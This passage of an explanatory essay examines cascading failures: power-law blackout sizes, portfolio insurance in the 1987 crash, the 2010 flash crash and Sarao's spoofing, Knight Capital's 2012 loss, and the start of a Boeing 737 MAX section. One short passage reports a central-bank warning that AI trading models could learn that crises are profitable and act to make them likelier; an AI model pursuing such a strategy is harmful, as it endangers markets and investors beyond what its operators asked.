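Ian Dobson, Benjamin Carreras and colleagues studied the sizes of past blackouts and found that they follow a power law, as Kornbluth, Cwilich and colleagues (2020), in *Distribution of blackouts in the power grid*, recount. Such a distribution has a heavy tail, which means that very large events are rare but much less rare than most people would expect. For large blackouts the formula is

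P(S > x) ≈ C·x^(−α)

where P(S > x) is the probability that a blackout is larger than x, C is a constant, and α determines how quickly large blackouts become rare.

Suppose that α is 1. The 2003 blackout, at 61,800 MW, was 100 times the size of a 618 MW blackout. Of all blackouts above 618 MW, the share above 61,800 MW would therefore be 100^(−1), or one in a hundred, and half would be above 1,236 MW. An exponential distribution, which has a thin tail, could also put half above 1,236 MW. But the share would halve again with each further 618 MW, so only 0.5^99, less than one in a billion billion billion, would be above 61,800 MW. A planner who had seen only small blackouts could not easily tell the two distributions apart, and one who chose the exponential would conclude that a blackout as large as the one in 2003 was virtually impossible.

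The true value of α is uncertain. In the simple cascade model in *Scale-free cascading failures* (2024), α is 1/2 when the grid is at a critical level of stress. One in ten blackouts above 618 MW would then be as large as the 2003 blackout, which is far too many. According to *Emergence of scale-free blackout sizes in power grids* (2020), methods that focus on the largest blackouts suggest that the average size is finite, which requires an α above 1.

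Researchers also disagree about what causes the power law in blackout sizes. Dobson and Carreras suggested that grids drive themselves towards a critical point. In their account, growing demand uses up spare capacity until a blackout prompts companies to add more, and the cycle repeats. *Emergence of scale-free blackout sizes* offers a simpler explanation, which is that city sizes also follow a power law and a failure that cuts off a city is as large as the city's demand. Kornbluth and colleagues note that other studies found mostly very small or very large blackouts, with little in between. Their own simulations suggest that the pattern depends on how much overload the lines tolerate and how the lines fail. *Scale-free cascading failures* concludes that there is too little evidence that real grids organise themselves as Dobson and Carreras proposed.

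The answer affects what preventing small blackouts can be expected to achieve. If grids drift towards a critical point, a company that prevents small blackouts may respond to its good record by running its lines closer to their limits. In simulations, Carreras, Dobson and colleagues found that measures against small blackouts could in some cases make large ones more frequent. If blackouts are large because cities are large, there is no reason to expect this effect. Either way, a fall in the number of small blackouts is weak evidence that a large one has become less likely. If α is 1, blackouts ten times as large are a tenth as common, so the few large ones cut off as much demand in total as the many small ones.

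Trimming trees is still worthwhile, since it would have prevented all three of the line failures that began the 2003 blackout. There is also a good case for load shedding when the grid is short of power or its lines are overloaded, because it means choosing a small blackout to avoid a large one. But operators have reason to hesitate. If someone at FirstEnergy had cut off a fifth of Cleveland and Akron at 15:30, he would probably have prevented the larger blackout, but he would have had great difficulty proving it. The Task Force recommended protection from lawsuits and retaliation for operators who shed load under approved guidelines.

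## Portfolio insurance and the stock market crash of 1987

On Monday 19 October 1987, the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large American companies, fell by 22.6 per cent. Its largest one-day fall in the crash of 1929 was 12.8 per cent. Some of the largest sellers were using portfolio insurance, a method that required them to sell shares whenever prices fell. Each was protecting its own fund, but their combined sales may have made the fall much worse.

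To investigate the crash, President Reagan appointed the Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms, usually known as the Brady Commission after its chairman, Nicholas Brady. Its 1988 report draws on records of individual trades and gives the most detailed account of who sold what.

### How portfolio insurance works

Suppose a pension fund wants to profit when share prices rise but must never be worth less than a certain amount, its floor. It could buy put options, which give their owner the right to sell shares at a fixed price. But according to *Two mysterious crashes*, a McGraw Hill textbook note, the market in options on share indices was too small for this in 1987. Hayne Leland and Mark Rubinstein, finance professors at Berkeley, had devised a substitute. They used the work of Fischer Black, Myron Scholes and Robert Merton, who had shown that an investor can imitate an option by constantly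 adjusting a mix of shares and cash.

The commercial programmes calculated this mixture with option formulas, but a simpler rule works in much the same way:

shares held = multiplier × (fund value − floor)

The fund keeps the rest in cash. With 100 in the fund, a floor of 80 and a multiplier of 3, it holds 3 × (100 − 80) = 60 in shares. The table shows the fund through two falls of 10 per cent.

| | Shares | Cash | Fund value | Shares allowed | Shares to sell |
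|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 60 | 40 | 100 | 60 | 0 |
| After a 10% fall | 54 | 40 | 94 | 42 | 12 |
| After another 10% fall | 37.8 | 52 | 89.8 | 29.4 | 8.4 |

As the fund gets closer to its floor, it holds fewer shares that could lose money. The rule requires it to buy shares when prices rise.

The protection works only if the fund can sell while prices are falling. If prices dropped by more than a third before it could trade, the fund would lose more than 20 of its 60 in shares and end up below its floor. Rubinstein (1988) wrote in *Portfolio Insurance and the Market Crash* that the method depended on low trading costs and on prices that moved without jumps, and that the crash undermined both conditions. Most programmes still kept their clients above the promised minimum, though many did worse than expected.

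### When many funds follow the same rule

A single fund can easily sell 12 of its 54 in shares, because the market is large and someone will want to buy them. If many funds use the rule, they all have to sell at the same time. Their selling lowers prices further, so they have to sell again.

The size of this effect depends on how much prices fall when investors sell a given amount. Suppose insured funds own 3 per cent of all shares. After a 10 per cent fall in prices, they sell 22 per cent of their holdings (12 ÷ 54), or about 0.67 per cent of the market. If selling 1 per cent of the market lowers prices by 1 per cent, the total fall stays below 11 per cent even after further rounds of selling. But if selling 1 per cent lowers prices by 10 per cent, the first round lowers prices by nearly another 7 percentage points, and the total fall eventually exceeds 20 per cent.

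No fund manager could solve this problem alone, because a fund that refused to sell would have lost its own protection without slowing the fall much. The insurance also encouraged funds to take more risk. The Brady Commission found that pension funds with portfolio insurance typically put more money into shares as the market rose, because they expected to be able to sell quickly. Railway companies had feared that safety devices would likewise encourage their workers to take risks.

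In *Counterperformativity*, MacKenzie and Bamford use the crash as their main example of a model whose use undermines its assumptions. The option theory treated extreme price movements as very rare, but hedging based on it could help cause one.

### 14 to 20 October 1987

The fall began on Wednesday 14 October with news that the American trade deficit was about $1.5 billion larger than investors had expected and that members of Congress had proposed ending tax benefits for company takeovers. The Dow lost 95 points that day, 57 on Thursday and 108 on Friday.

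Most portfolio insurers sold index futures in Chicago instead of shares in New York. Index futures track the value of a whole index and are quicker and cheaper to trade. When the futures became cheaper than the shares they represented, traders called index arbitrageurs bought the futures and sold the shares, which spread the fall from Chicago to New York. In *The Crash of 1987*, Bookstaber (2017), who was at the centre of these events, blames the crash on the combination of automatic selling and the difference in speed between the two markets.

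By Friday evening the market had fallen about 10 per cent in three days. The Brady Commission estimated that portfolio insurance covered $60 billion to $90 billion of shares, and that a typical model required a fund to sell over 20 per cent of its shares after such a fall. Insurers should therefore have sold at least $12 billion (20 per cent of $60 billion), but they had sold less than $4 billion. One client had followed its adviser's instructions exactly, and over the weekend the adviser told it to sell 70 per cent of its remaining shares on Monday.

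A few institutions did much of Monday's selling. Three portfolio insurers sold just under $2 billion of shares, out of a total of just under $21 billion on the New York Stock Exchange. In the futures market, three portfolio insurers sold the equivalent of another $2.8 billion of shares. One institution sold 13 batches of shares worth almost $100 million each. Portfolio insurers made over 40 per cent of the sales in the main futures market, excluding those by market makers (dealers who continuously buy and sell). Even so, they sold only a small part of the $20 billion to $30 billion that the Commission estimated their models required over the whole episode.

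Computers calculated how much to sell, but people still placed many of the orders. Financial History (2018) describes Leland and Rubinstein arriving at their firm's Los Angeles office that Monday to find its trader with a telephone receiver in each hand. The insurers had the whole weekend to think about stopping their sales, and hours on Monday to do it. But each was responsible only to its own clients, and nobody was in charge of how much they sold in total.

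On Tuesday the stock exchange barred its member firms from using its automated order system for their own index arbitrage. This reduced selling in New York, but it also removed buyers from the futures market, which fell by 27 per cent between 10 a.m. and 12.15 p.m. The Chicago Mercantile Exchange then suspended futures trading for 50 minutes. The Dow rose by 125 points in 45 minutes, and lost almost 100 in the half hour after futures trading resumed. This suggests that selling in futures was holding share prices down, although it happened only once and the market had other reasons to move. The futures market's loss of buyers from New York resembles what happened to the Northeast in the 2003 blackout, when it lost its connection to the rest of the grid and had too little generation of its own.

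The greater danger was that firms would be unable to pay one another. Exchanges demanded cash from traders whose positions had lost value, and late payments led to rumours that a clearing house, which guarantees trades, might fail. The Federal Reserve promised to supply money to the financial system and urged banks to keep lending. *A Brief History of the 1987 Stock Market Crash* (Carlson, 2007) reports that Citicorp's chairman said its loans to securities firms reached $1.4 billion that day, compared with a usual $200 million to $400 million. The Dow closed up 102 points.

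### Why other investors could not recognise the selling

When a fund sells shares because a formula requires it, the sale reflects no new information about the companies. If other investors had known that formulas were behind the selling, some would have bought the shares as a bargain. But they couldn't distinguish these orders from those of investors who had discovered bad news, so many had good reason to treat the falling price as a sign that somebody knew something they didn't.

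If funds had bought real put options, the prices and volume of those options would have given some indication of how much protection investors wanted. Portfolio insurers instead kept their plans in their own computers. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market, concluded that other investors could not judge how much selling was coming and may have been less willing to buy as a result. The exchanges could not easily find out either, because, as the Brady Commission noted, none of the stock exchanges had a system showing which customers were behind the trades and when they had traded.

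Some professional traders understood that portfolio insurers were behind with their sales, so they sold first and hoped to buy back at lower prices. Announcing the planned sales might have attracted buyers, but it might also have encouraged more traders to sell ahead of the insurers.

### The dispute over the cause

According to *Stock Market Crashes* (1993), from the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston, the most widely held explanation is that portfolio insurance and index arbitrage turned a moderate decline into a crash. Fischer Black, whose work on options underlies portfolio insurance, observed that no sensational headline had set off the crash. The few very large sellers all seemed to follow strategies that required them to sell as prices fell.

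The strongest evidence against blaming portfolio insurance comes from abroad. Roll (1988), in *The International Crash of October 1987*, found that 19 of 23 national markets fell by more than 20 per cent. In local currency, the American fall was the fifth smallest. Markets with computer-directed trading tended to fall less, and the best predictor of a market's fall was how strongly it had responded to world price movements in earlier years. Meltzer (1988), in *Learning From the London Market*, pointed out that London, which had very little portfolio insurance, fell about as far as New York.

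These comparisons make it unlikely that portfolio insurance was the only cause. But a market's usual response to world prices explains why some countries fell further than others, not why they all fell at once. The fall could have spread from New York, a possibility Roll accepts in *Price volatility, international market links, and their implications for regulatory policies* (1989). Several Asian markets crashed before New York on 19 October, but New York had already fallen heavily the previous Friday. Meltzer reports that American share prices swung more violently than those in London or Tokyo during the crash, although the three markets had been about equally volatile that summer. He attributes London's calmer trading to its system of competing dealers, but portfolio insurance could explain part of the difference.

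In *Comments on the Market Crash* (1988), Leland and Rubinstein replied that insurers had sold only 0.2 per cent of the market's value on 19 October, and asked how that could lower prices by 20 per cent. At that rate, selling 1 per cent of the market would lower prices by 100 per cent, ten times the higher figure in the example above. The economist Merton Miller had similar doubts.

Kyle and Obizhaeva (2016), in *Large Bets and Stock Market Crashes*, argue that reasoning of this kind greatly underestimates the effect of selling across the whole market. In their theory, trading runs much faster in the whole market than in one company's shares. Selling a tenth of a day's volume in the whole market therefore affects prices like selling a tenth of the daily volume in one company's shares for many days in a row. The insurers' sales were equal to about two thirds of an average day's volume. Using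 a formula based on more than 400,000 orders in individual shares, Kyle and Obizhaeva estimated that these sales would lower prices by about 17 per cent, roughly half of the actual 32 per cent fall. The formula is not very precise, however. For the 1929 crash it predicts a fall of 46 per cent, but the actual fall was 25 per cent.

They also describe an event three days after the crash that makes Leland and Rubinstein's argument less convincing. Sell orders worth only 2.3 per cent of an average day's trading reached the futures market as it opened, and futures fell by 22 per cent before recovering within minutes. Small sales can therefore accompany very large falls, at least briefly, when the seller is in a hurry.

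In the same article, however, Leland and Rubinstein considered both a panic and the actions of a few large traders plausible explanations, but thought other evidence was hard to reconcile with them. They also accepted that if either explanation was right, economists would have to reject their standard model of how markets work.

Some participants in the debate had a stake in its outcome. Leland and Rubinstein's firm sold portfolio insurance. The Chicago Mercantile Exchange, whose inquiry concluded that portfolio insurance could not by itself explain the crash, ran the market where portfolio insurers did most of their selling. On the other side, Kyle had worked for the Brady Commission.

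Portfolio insurance probably made American share prices fall faster and further, but it did not cause the whole fall. The Dow stood at about 2,500 before the crash and settled between 1,900 and 2,000 in the following weeks. If mechanical selling had been the only problem, prices should have recovered much more of their loss once it stopped. Wigmore (1998), in *Revisiting the October 1987 Crash*, points to high share prices, rising interest rates and the threat to takeovers as reasons for the panic, but accepts that portfolio insurance overwhelmed the dealers on the exchange floor.

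### Warnings before the crash

The crash should not have been a complete surprise. On 12 October, a week before it, the Wall Street Journal reported fears that portfolio insurance "could snowball into a stunning rout for stocks", as Carlson recounts. The SEC had published a study describing how such a cascade might happen. On the day of the crash, academics were attending a conference on the possibility that portfolio insurance would cause a "market meltdown", according to Kyle and Obizhaeva.

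Experts disagreed about how serious the danger was, so calling every fund that used portfolio insurance reckless is too harsh. But the firms selling it had good reason to ask how much their competitors would have to sell at the same time. They accepted a risk without knowing its size, and people who had never bought the insurance shared the losses.

### The origin of circuit breakers

The Brady Commission recommended circuit breakers, rules that halt trading automatically when prices move too far. It argued that a pause would give firms time to settle their debts and buyers time to work out what shares were worth. Known limits might also discourage funds from assuming they could always sell quickly. The halts had to cover shares, futures and options together, because restricting one market while another stayed open had proved dangerous on Tuesday.

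The Los Angeles Times' *Panel Proposes Single Agency to Oversee Wall St* (1988) reported that many on Wall Street thought the Commission's proposals too radical. There was also a practical objection that investors may rush to sell if they expect a halt. Shortly after 1 p.m. on 19 October, news spread that the SEC's chairman might discuss a brief halt with the exchange, and traders reportedly sold more, fearing they would be unable to sell later. Gould (1988), a Treasury official, testified the following June that narrow limits would cause frequent shutdowns and defeat their own purpose.

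The New York Stock Exchange adopted its first market-wide circuit breakers in October 1988, and exchanges have since used such halts in crises. Under the original rules, trading stopped for an hour if the Dow fell 250 points and for two hours if it fell 400. Had these rules applied on 19 October 1987, the first halt would have come before 2 p.m. and given buyers an hour to decide what shares were worth, but portfolio insurers would still have had billions of dollars of shares to sell when trading resumed.

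## The flash crash of 2010 and the Knight Capital loss of 2012

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices fell by 5 to 6 per cent in under five minutes and recovered most of the loss over the next quarter of an hour. The Dow was down about 1,000 points on the day at its lowest and closed down 347. In the 1987 crash, people had placed many of the portfolio insurers' orders by hand, and the selling lasted for days. By 2010 the main futures market was fully electronic, and the steepest part of the fall was over before most people could have found out what was happening.

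The flash crash of 2010 came from the way many firms' computers reacted to one another. Two years later, the broker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in 45 minutes because it made a mistake installing its own software.

### One fund's selling program

The SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures, published a joint report on the crash that September, as part of the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* (2010). They traced the crash to the market in E-minis, which are futures on the S&P 500 index of large American companies. Prices had been falling all day because of the debt crisis in Europe. At 2.32 p.m. a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a further fall in the shares it held. The regulators did not name the company, but news outlets widely identified it as Waddell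 & Reed, a Kansas firm, according to CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010).

The company delegated the sale to a computer program. Each minute, the program was set to sell 9 per cent of the number of contracts traded in the previous minute, regardless of the price or how quickly this used up the order. Tying sales to volume usually makes sense, because heavy trading tends to mean there are plenty of buyers. But volume also rises when the same contracts change hands repeatedly.

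High-frequency traders use fast computers to buy and sell constantly, and they rarely hold anything for long. They bought some of the fund's contracts and soon resold them, often to one another. Suppose 20,000 contracts change hands in one minute, so the program sells 1,800 in the next. If fast traders then pass contracts around until volume reaches 40,000, the program sells 3,600, although no new investor has arrived to buy them.

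The program sold about 35,000 contracts in the 13 minutes to 2.45. If those sales made up 9 per cent of trading volume, the market averaged about 30,000 contracts a minute (35,000 ÷ 0.09 ÷ 13), roughly twice the average for the trading day. High-frequency traders passed contracts back and forth most intensely between 2.45.13 and 2.45.27. According to the joint report, they bought and sold more than 27,000 contracts in those 14 seconds, about half of all trading, while their combined holdings grew by only about 200. By then, buyers' standing orders had fallen to less than 1 per cent of their level that morning.

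In a statement quoted in FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in 'flash crash' probe*, Waddell & Reed pointed out that its 75,000 contracts were only about 1 per cent of the 5.7 million traded that day, and said that the market normally absorbed such trades easily. Leland and Rubinstein had defended portfolio insurance in much the same way, and the argument has the same weakness. The effect of a sale depends on its size relative to what other people are willing to hold, and total volume is a poor guide to that when traders are passing the same contracts around.

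The company also had a safer method. In an earlier sale of similar size, according to the joint report, it combined manual trading with programs that took account of price and time. The first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours to sell that time, compared with about 20 minutes on 6 May. James Angel, a finance professor at Georgetown University, told the Los Angeles Times (2010) that the 6 May sale was "a case of sloppy order execution". That seems fair, though nobody at the company had reason to expect such a large and rapid fall.

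The sale alone does not explain the crash. After 2.45 the program sold the remaining 40,000 contracts in about six minutes, more than twice as fast as before, yet prices rose because buyers had come back.

### What the fast traders did

In *The Flash Crash*, published in 2017, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues examined every E-mini trade made from 3 to 6 May 2010, covering more than 15,000 accounts. The 16 accounts they classed as high-frequency traders made about 34 per cent of the trading volume on the three days before the crash and 29 per cent on the day itself. The study compared second-by-second changes in these traders' holdings with changes in price, and found that the relationship between the two did not change significantly as prices fell.

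By this measure, the fast traders traded as usual and did not panic. They bought a little, held it briefly and sold. Together they never held more than about 4,000 contracts, and shortly before the fall ended they quickly sold about 2,000. But from 2.32 to 2.45, investors making lasting sales sold about 34,000 more contracts than investors making lasting purchases bought. Most of the difference went to traders who probably sold shares in New York at the same time, which spread the fall to the stock market, as index arbitrage had done in 1987.

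High-frequency traders also tended to buy just before prices rose and sell just before they fell. On the three earlier days, they made 34 per cent of all purchases at the sellers' asking price, but 58 per cent of those in the last 100 contracts before the price went up. Kirilenko and colleagues think this fits a strategy of trading against slower traders' orders before those traders can update them. Anyone who treated these firms as a substitute for market makers was relying on them to keep buying in a falling market, which the firms had never promised to do.

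The finding has limits. The study treats a period of more than 13 minutes as the fall, but the steepest part took up only about the last four, so the test could easily miss a change in the final seconds. The data cover only completed trades, so they cannot show whether fast traders withdrew their standing orders. The study also does not independently confirm the official account, because the regulators based part of their report on an early version of the study.

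### The five-second pause

At 2.45.28 an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped E-mini trading for five seconds. The exchange had designed the safeguard to act when a chain of automatic sales would otherwise push the price too far. Traders could still place, change or cancel orders during the pause, and the market reopened with an auction. Prices steadied at once and then rose.

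Nobody can work out in five seconds why a market is falling. The pause probably helped anyway, because it briefly broke the tight coupling between one sale and the next, which let buyers' orders build up before trading restarted.

Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016) suggest another possible reason for the recovery in their draft paper *The Flash Crash: A New Deconstruction*. As the crash began, reports of trades in a large S&P 500 fund started to reach the market late. Once the delay reached 90 seconds, the reports were labelled as delayed, and prices recovered immediately afterwards. Traders may have withdrawn because the prices they saw made no sense, and returned once they knew why. The researchers call this idea preliminary, and the slow reports may simply have been a result of the frantic trading. Because the label appeared shortly after the pause, the timing cannot show whether the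 label or the pause mattered more.

The pause applied only to futures, and many individual shares kept falling. Shares in the consultancy Accenture fell from $39.98 at 2.46 to one cent at 2.49, and were back at $39.51 by 2.50. Between 2.40 and 3.00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 shares and funds took place at prices at least 60 per cent away from those at 2.40. The exchanges later cancelled such trades, so some of the harm could be undone. In his *Statement of Commissioner Bart Chilton Regarding Preliminary CFTC-SEC Staff Findings*, the CFTC commissioner Bart Chilton called for "deep breath mechanisms" because computers could trade far faster than the market could restore order.

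### The prosecution of Navinder Sarao

When the joint report came out, Chilton (2010) concluded in *Crash Cart* that "there was no one culprit". In April 2015, British police arrested Navinder Singh Sarao, who traded from a bedroom in his parents' house in London. The American authorities accused him of spoofing, which means placing orders one intends to cancel, to mislead other traders about how many people want to buy or sell. If he caused the flash crash, it shouldn't be classed as an accident without a culprit.

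According to the CFTC (2015), Sarao had modified an ordinary trading platform to keep four to six very large sell orders in the E-mini market at once. Whenever the price moved, the program moved the orders to stay at least three or four price steps away from the best offer, where other traders could see them but were unlikely to trade with them. On 6 May the program ran for nearly four and a half hours and changed its orders more than 81,000 times, but only 81 contracts were traded. The CFTC's *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay* (2016) values the orders at $170 million to $200 million, or 20 to 29 per cent of all sell orders in that market.

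Sarao pleaded guilty in 2016 to one count of spoofing and one of wire fraud. In the civil case he accepted that he had contributed to an extreme imbalance between sell and buy orders, and a court ordered him to pay more than $38 million. Although his admission is good evidence of what he did, it only weakly supports conclusions about what caused the crash. He had faced 22 charges with a combined maximum of 380 years in prison, which gave him a strong reason to agree, and he had no special knowledge of how the rest of the market had reacted to his orders.

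The timing also counts against Sarao being the main cause. His program cancelled its orders at 2.40, a minute or two before the steepest fall began. The CFTC argued that the imbalance had already driven buyers away. That is possible, but removing up to 29 per cent of the sell orders should have eased the pressure on prices. The CFTC also alleged that he used the program on more than 400 trading days between 2010 and 2015. If the spoofing was enough to cause a crash, it probably would have caused others on those days.

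Aldrich and colleagues used the full record of E-mini orders, timed to the millisecond, to measure how much an imbalance among orders far from the current price affected later prices, and found little or no effect. They concluded that Sarao was "highly unlikely" to have caused the crash, and that the fund's large order in an already unsettled market was enough to explain it. They also argued that even if the crash would not have happened without Sarao, neither he nor anyone else could have foreseen it. Terrence Hendershott, an expert for the CFTC, had argued that the imbalance might have been partly responsible, and Aldrich and colleagues concede one way he could be right. If other firms' programs were reacting to orders far from the current price, Sarao's orders might have scared off slower investors, and nobody can now rule this out.

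Sarao probably made a weak market slightly weaker. He intended to deceive people and move prices a little, and he deserved to be punished for it, but there is no good evidence that he intended anything like the crash. The flash crash therefore still counts as unintended harm, even though one of the many people who may have contributed to it was a criminal.

In January 2020 a judge in Chicago sentenced Sarao to a year of home detention. He had already spent four months in a London jail, and prosecutors had asked her not to send him back to prison, citing his help with other cases and his diagnosis of Asperger's syndrome. The Los Angeles Times' *Trader blamed for 2010 'flash crash' gets no jail for spoofing* (2020) reported the authorities' view that his orders had helped start the crash. Sarao had full control of his own program, so he was not in a moral crumple zone. But blaming one dishonest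 trader is easier than explaining a badly chosen selling rule and a shortage of buyers, and it suggests that less needs fixing.

### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight handled about a tenth of all trading in American listed shares. It sent many of its orders through a program called SMARS, which split each customer's order into smaller ones and sent them to the exchanges. In July 2012 Knight was updating SMARS for a New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors, due to start on 1 August. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) explains what went wrong.

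SMARS still contained an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg relied on a counter to stop it once it had bought or sold enough shares. If a customer wanted 1,000 shares and SMARS bought them 100 at a time, the counter stopped it after the tenth purchase. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and did not check whether Power Peg still worked. Without the counter, Power Peg would keep buying after the order was filled.

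This did no harm while nothing activated Power Peg. But the new code reused the marker that had once activated it. Knight meant to replace the old code on all eight of its SMARS servers, so that the marker would activate the new function instead. A technician missed one server. Knight did not require a second person to check the work, and nobody noticed the mistake.

At about 8.01 a.m. on 1 August, an internal system began sending emails that mentioned SMARS and gave the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight staff received 97 of them before the market opened at 9.30. The company had not designed these messages as alarms, and staff generally didn't read them. The SEC rightly considered them a chance to prevent the accident, though the warning looks clearer in hindsight than it was. Power Peg was supposed to be disabled, so an employee who opened one might have found it reassuring, even though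 it was odd for a function retired nine years earlier to be producing messages at all.

When the market opened, seven servers worked correctly. The eighth activated Power Peg and kept sending orders long after it had filled the customers' orders. Another part of Knight's system had recorded that the customers' orders were complete, but it did not pass this to SMARS. From 212 customer orders, SMARS produced more than 4 million trades in 45 minutes, or about 1,500 a second.

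Senior staff soon saw a large position building up in one of Knight's accounts. The account had a $2 million limit, but no automatic control stopped orders once it was exceeded. The monitoring screen did not display the limit, and it fell behind when trading was heavy. By the end, Knight had bought about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own. Together, these positions were over three thousand times the account's limit.

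Knight's engineers tried to find the fault while SMARS was still trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, a natural thing to try when a system fails on the day of an update. But the trouble came from the server that had never received the new code. Removing it from the others made the problem worse, because the marker then activated Power Peg on those seven servers too. Like the operators at Three Mile Island, the engineers had acted on a plausible but wrong diagnosis.

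Knight's staff could have stopped the losses without a correct diagnosis by disconnecting SMARS from the market, but Knight had no procedure for deciding when to do this. The loss averaged about $10 million a minute ($460 million ÷ 45), so if it built up evenly, disconnecting after five minutes would have limited it to around $50 million. If the disconnection had turned out to be a mistake, Knight would have lost some business and had to make some embarrassing phone calls to customers.

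### How far Knight was negligent

Knight's loss surprised the people who suffered it, but it was also a clear case of negligence. In November 2010, six months after the flash crash, the SEC had adopted a rule requiring brokers to have controls that block mistaken orders and orders above a set financial limit. Knight's compliance staff listed the company's existing controls and confirmed that they worked, but did not ask what would happen if SMARS itself malfunctioned. The rule also required the chief executive to certify each year that the controls complied with it. The certificate signed in March 2012 said only that Knight had "processes" in place to comply. The chief executive did not notice this drafting error, and the SEC found that the certificate broke the rule.

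Knight had also received a warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks accidentally used data from a weekend test to set real prices on Monday morning and lost nearly $7.5 million. The company fixed that system and added an item to a checklist. The SEC criticised it for preventing only an exact repetition, without considering whether other systems could also send mistaken orders.

Many people contributed to the loss, including those who left Power Peg on the servers in 2003, moved its counter in 2005 and missed a server in 2012. The SEC did not name the technician, who would have been the obvious person to blame. It held the company responsible, reasoning that a simple double-check could have caught the mistake. Knight agreed to pay $12 million without admitting or denying the findings, in what the SEC (2013) described as its first case under the new rule. By then investors had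 saved Knight from bankruptcy and it had merged with a rival, Getco, according to Finextra's *Knight Capital reaches $12m SEC settlement over IT meltdown*.

### One firm's accident and a whole market's

At Knight, the people who could see the losses worked for the same company as the people who could switch off the program. They had 45 minutes to act, and would have had another hour and a half before that if anyone had read the emails. The program traded so fast that delay was expensive, but they still had time to intervene.

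In the flash crash no firm was in that position. The fund could see its own sales but not how many of the other trades were the same contracts changing hands repeatedly. Each high-frequency trader could see that its own holdings were small. Anyone who wanted to intervene had about ten minutes between the start of the sale and the steepest fall, and for most of that time the market's decline looked ordinary. The regulators, who could demand everyone's records, took almost five months to publish an explanation. Even then, as Aldrich and colleagues point out, outside analysts could not see how the trading programs worked or rerun the day with one of them removed.

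The rule that Knight broke would have done little to prevent the flash crash. The fund intended to sell as much as it did, so a check for faulty or duplicate orders would have let its order through. A market can crash even if every firm in it has sound controls of this kind.

### Trading models that act alike

Financial authorities now have a similar worry about AI. In April 2025 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that firms using AI to trade might take similar positions and react the same way under stress, which would amplify a shock. The committee also said that a model could learn that crises are profitable and act in ways that make them more likely. Sarao's case suggests that existing law could deal with a person who did this on purpose, but it is less clear whom to prosecute if a model learned the strategy without anyone asking for it.

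*Explainable Patterns in Cryptocurrency Microstructure* (2026) tested a trading model on the sudden fall in cryptocurrency prices on 10 October 2025. The model relied mainly on the imbalance between buy and sell orders, which Sarao had falsified. It detected the build-up of selling, bet on a fall and made a large profit. The paper warns that if many traders used similar models, a small dip could create an imbalance that triggers automatic selling, which would increase the imbalance. The test did not check this prediction, because it involved only one model and did not measure how many traders already use similar ones.

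The model was also easy to sway. At one point, a single large buy order close to the current price made it forecast a sharp rise, and it acted on the forecast immediately. Aldrich and colleagues found that fake orders far from the current price had little effect in 2010, but that is less reassuring in a market where many programs respond to the order book this way.

In the simulation by Aldrich and colleagues, the chance of another flash crash depends on the ratio of fast traders who use up other people's orders to slower investors who trade on what a company is worth. Regulators could try to measure that ratio. An AI agent that studied company accounts and bought when shares became cheap would make the market steadier, while one that followed the order book would make it more fragile. A firm cannot discover the danger by testing only its own model. In the cryptocurrency crash, the model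 made a large profit in its test, and the harm would come only if enough other firms saw the same result and copied it.

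## The Boeing 737 MAX, 2018 to 2019: how far the lack of intent excuses

Knight Capital's staff knew which program was trading but had no procedure for disconnecting it. The pilots of Lion Air flight 610 had two switches beside them that would have stopped the software pushing their Boeing 737 MAX towards the sea, but Boeing had not told pilots that the software existed. The aircraft crashed on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019 the same software helped bring down Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, killing 157 people.

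Nobody at Boeing wanted an aircraft to crash, but the company later accepted responsibility for two employees deceiving the regulator about this software. That makes the case a hard test of the idea that harm can happen without villains.

### Why Boeing added MCAS

In 2011 Airbus was offering airlines a more fuel-efficient version of its A320. Boeing thought it had no time to design a new aircraft, so it decided to put larger engines on the 737, a design from 1967. The existing engines hung only 17 inches above the ground. To make room for the new ones, Boeing mounted them higher and further forward, which changed how the aircraft handled at a high angle of attack, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020).

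The angle of attack is the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If it grows too large, the wing loses lift and the aircraft stalls. On the MAX, engine thrust at a high angle of attack tended to push the nose up further. In one steep, fast turn that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) requires as a test, the control column also slackened as pilots pulled it back, although the rules required the force to change smoothly. Boeing first tried small metal vanes on the wings. When those did not solve the problem, it turned to software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS).

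MCAS pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. It acted only when the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps retracted and a sensor showed a high angle of attack. Pilots could interrupt it with the trim switches on the control wheel, which also move the stabiliser. But if the sensor still showed a high angle five seconds later, MCAS pushed the nose down again.

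The first version of MCAS dealt only with rare manoeuvres at high speed. It could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees, and it acted only if a second kind of sensor confirmed that the aircraft was manoeuvring hard. In March 2016 Boeing extended MCAS to lower speeds, where the stabiliser has to move further to have the same effect, and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. The engineers also removed the check by the second kind of sensor, because an aircraft can approach a stall at low speed without manoeuvring hard. MCAS now depended on a single angle-of-attack sensor, although the aircraft carried two and an earlier MCAS on a Boeing military tanker had compared two.

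The limit applied to each activation and not to the total. The Seattle Times pointed out that MCAS therefore had effectively unlimited power, because it could activate repeatedly. On the stabiliser's scale, 4.7 units is level flight and 0 is fully nose-down. If the stabiliser started at 5.4 and the pilots did not respond, two full activations of 2.5 units each would leave it at about 0.4.

### What Boeing told the regulator and the pilots

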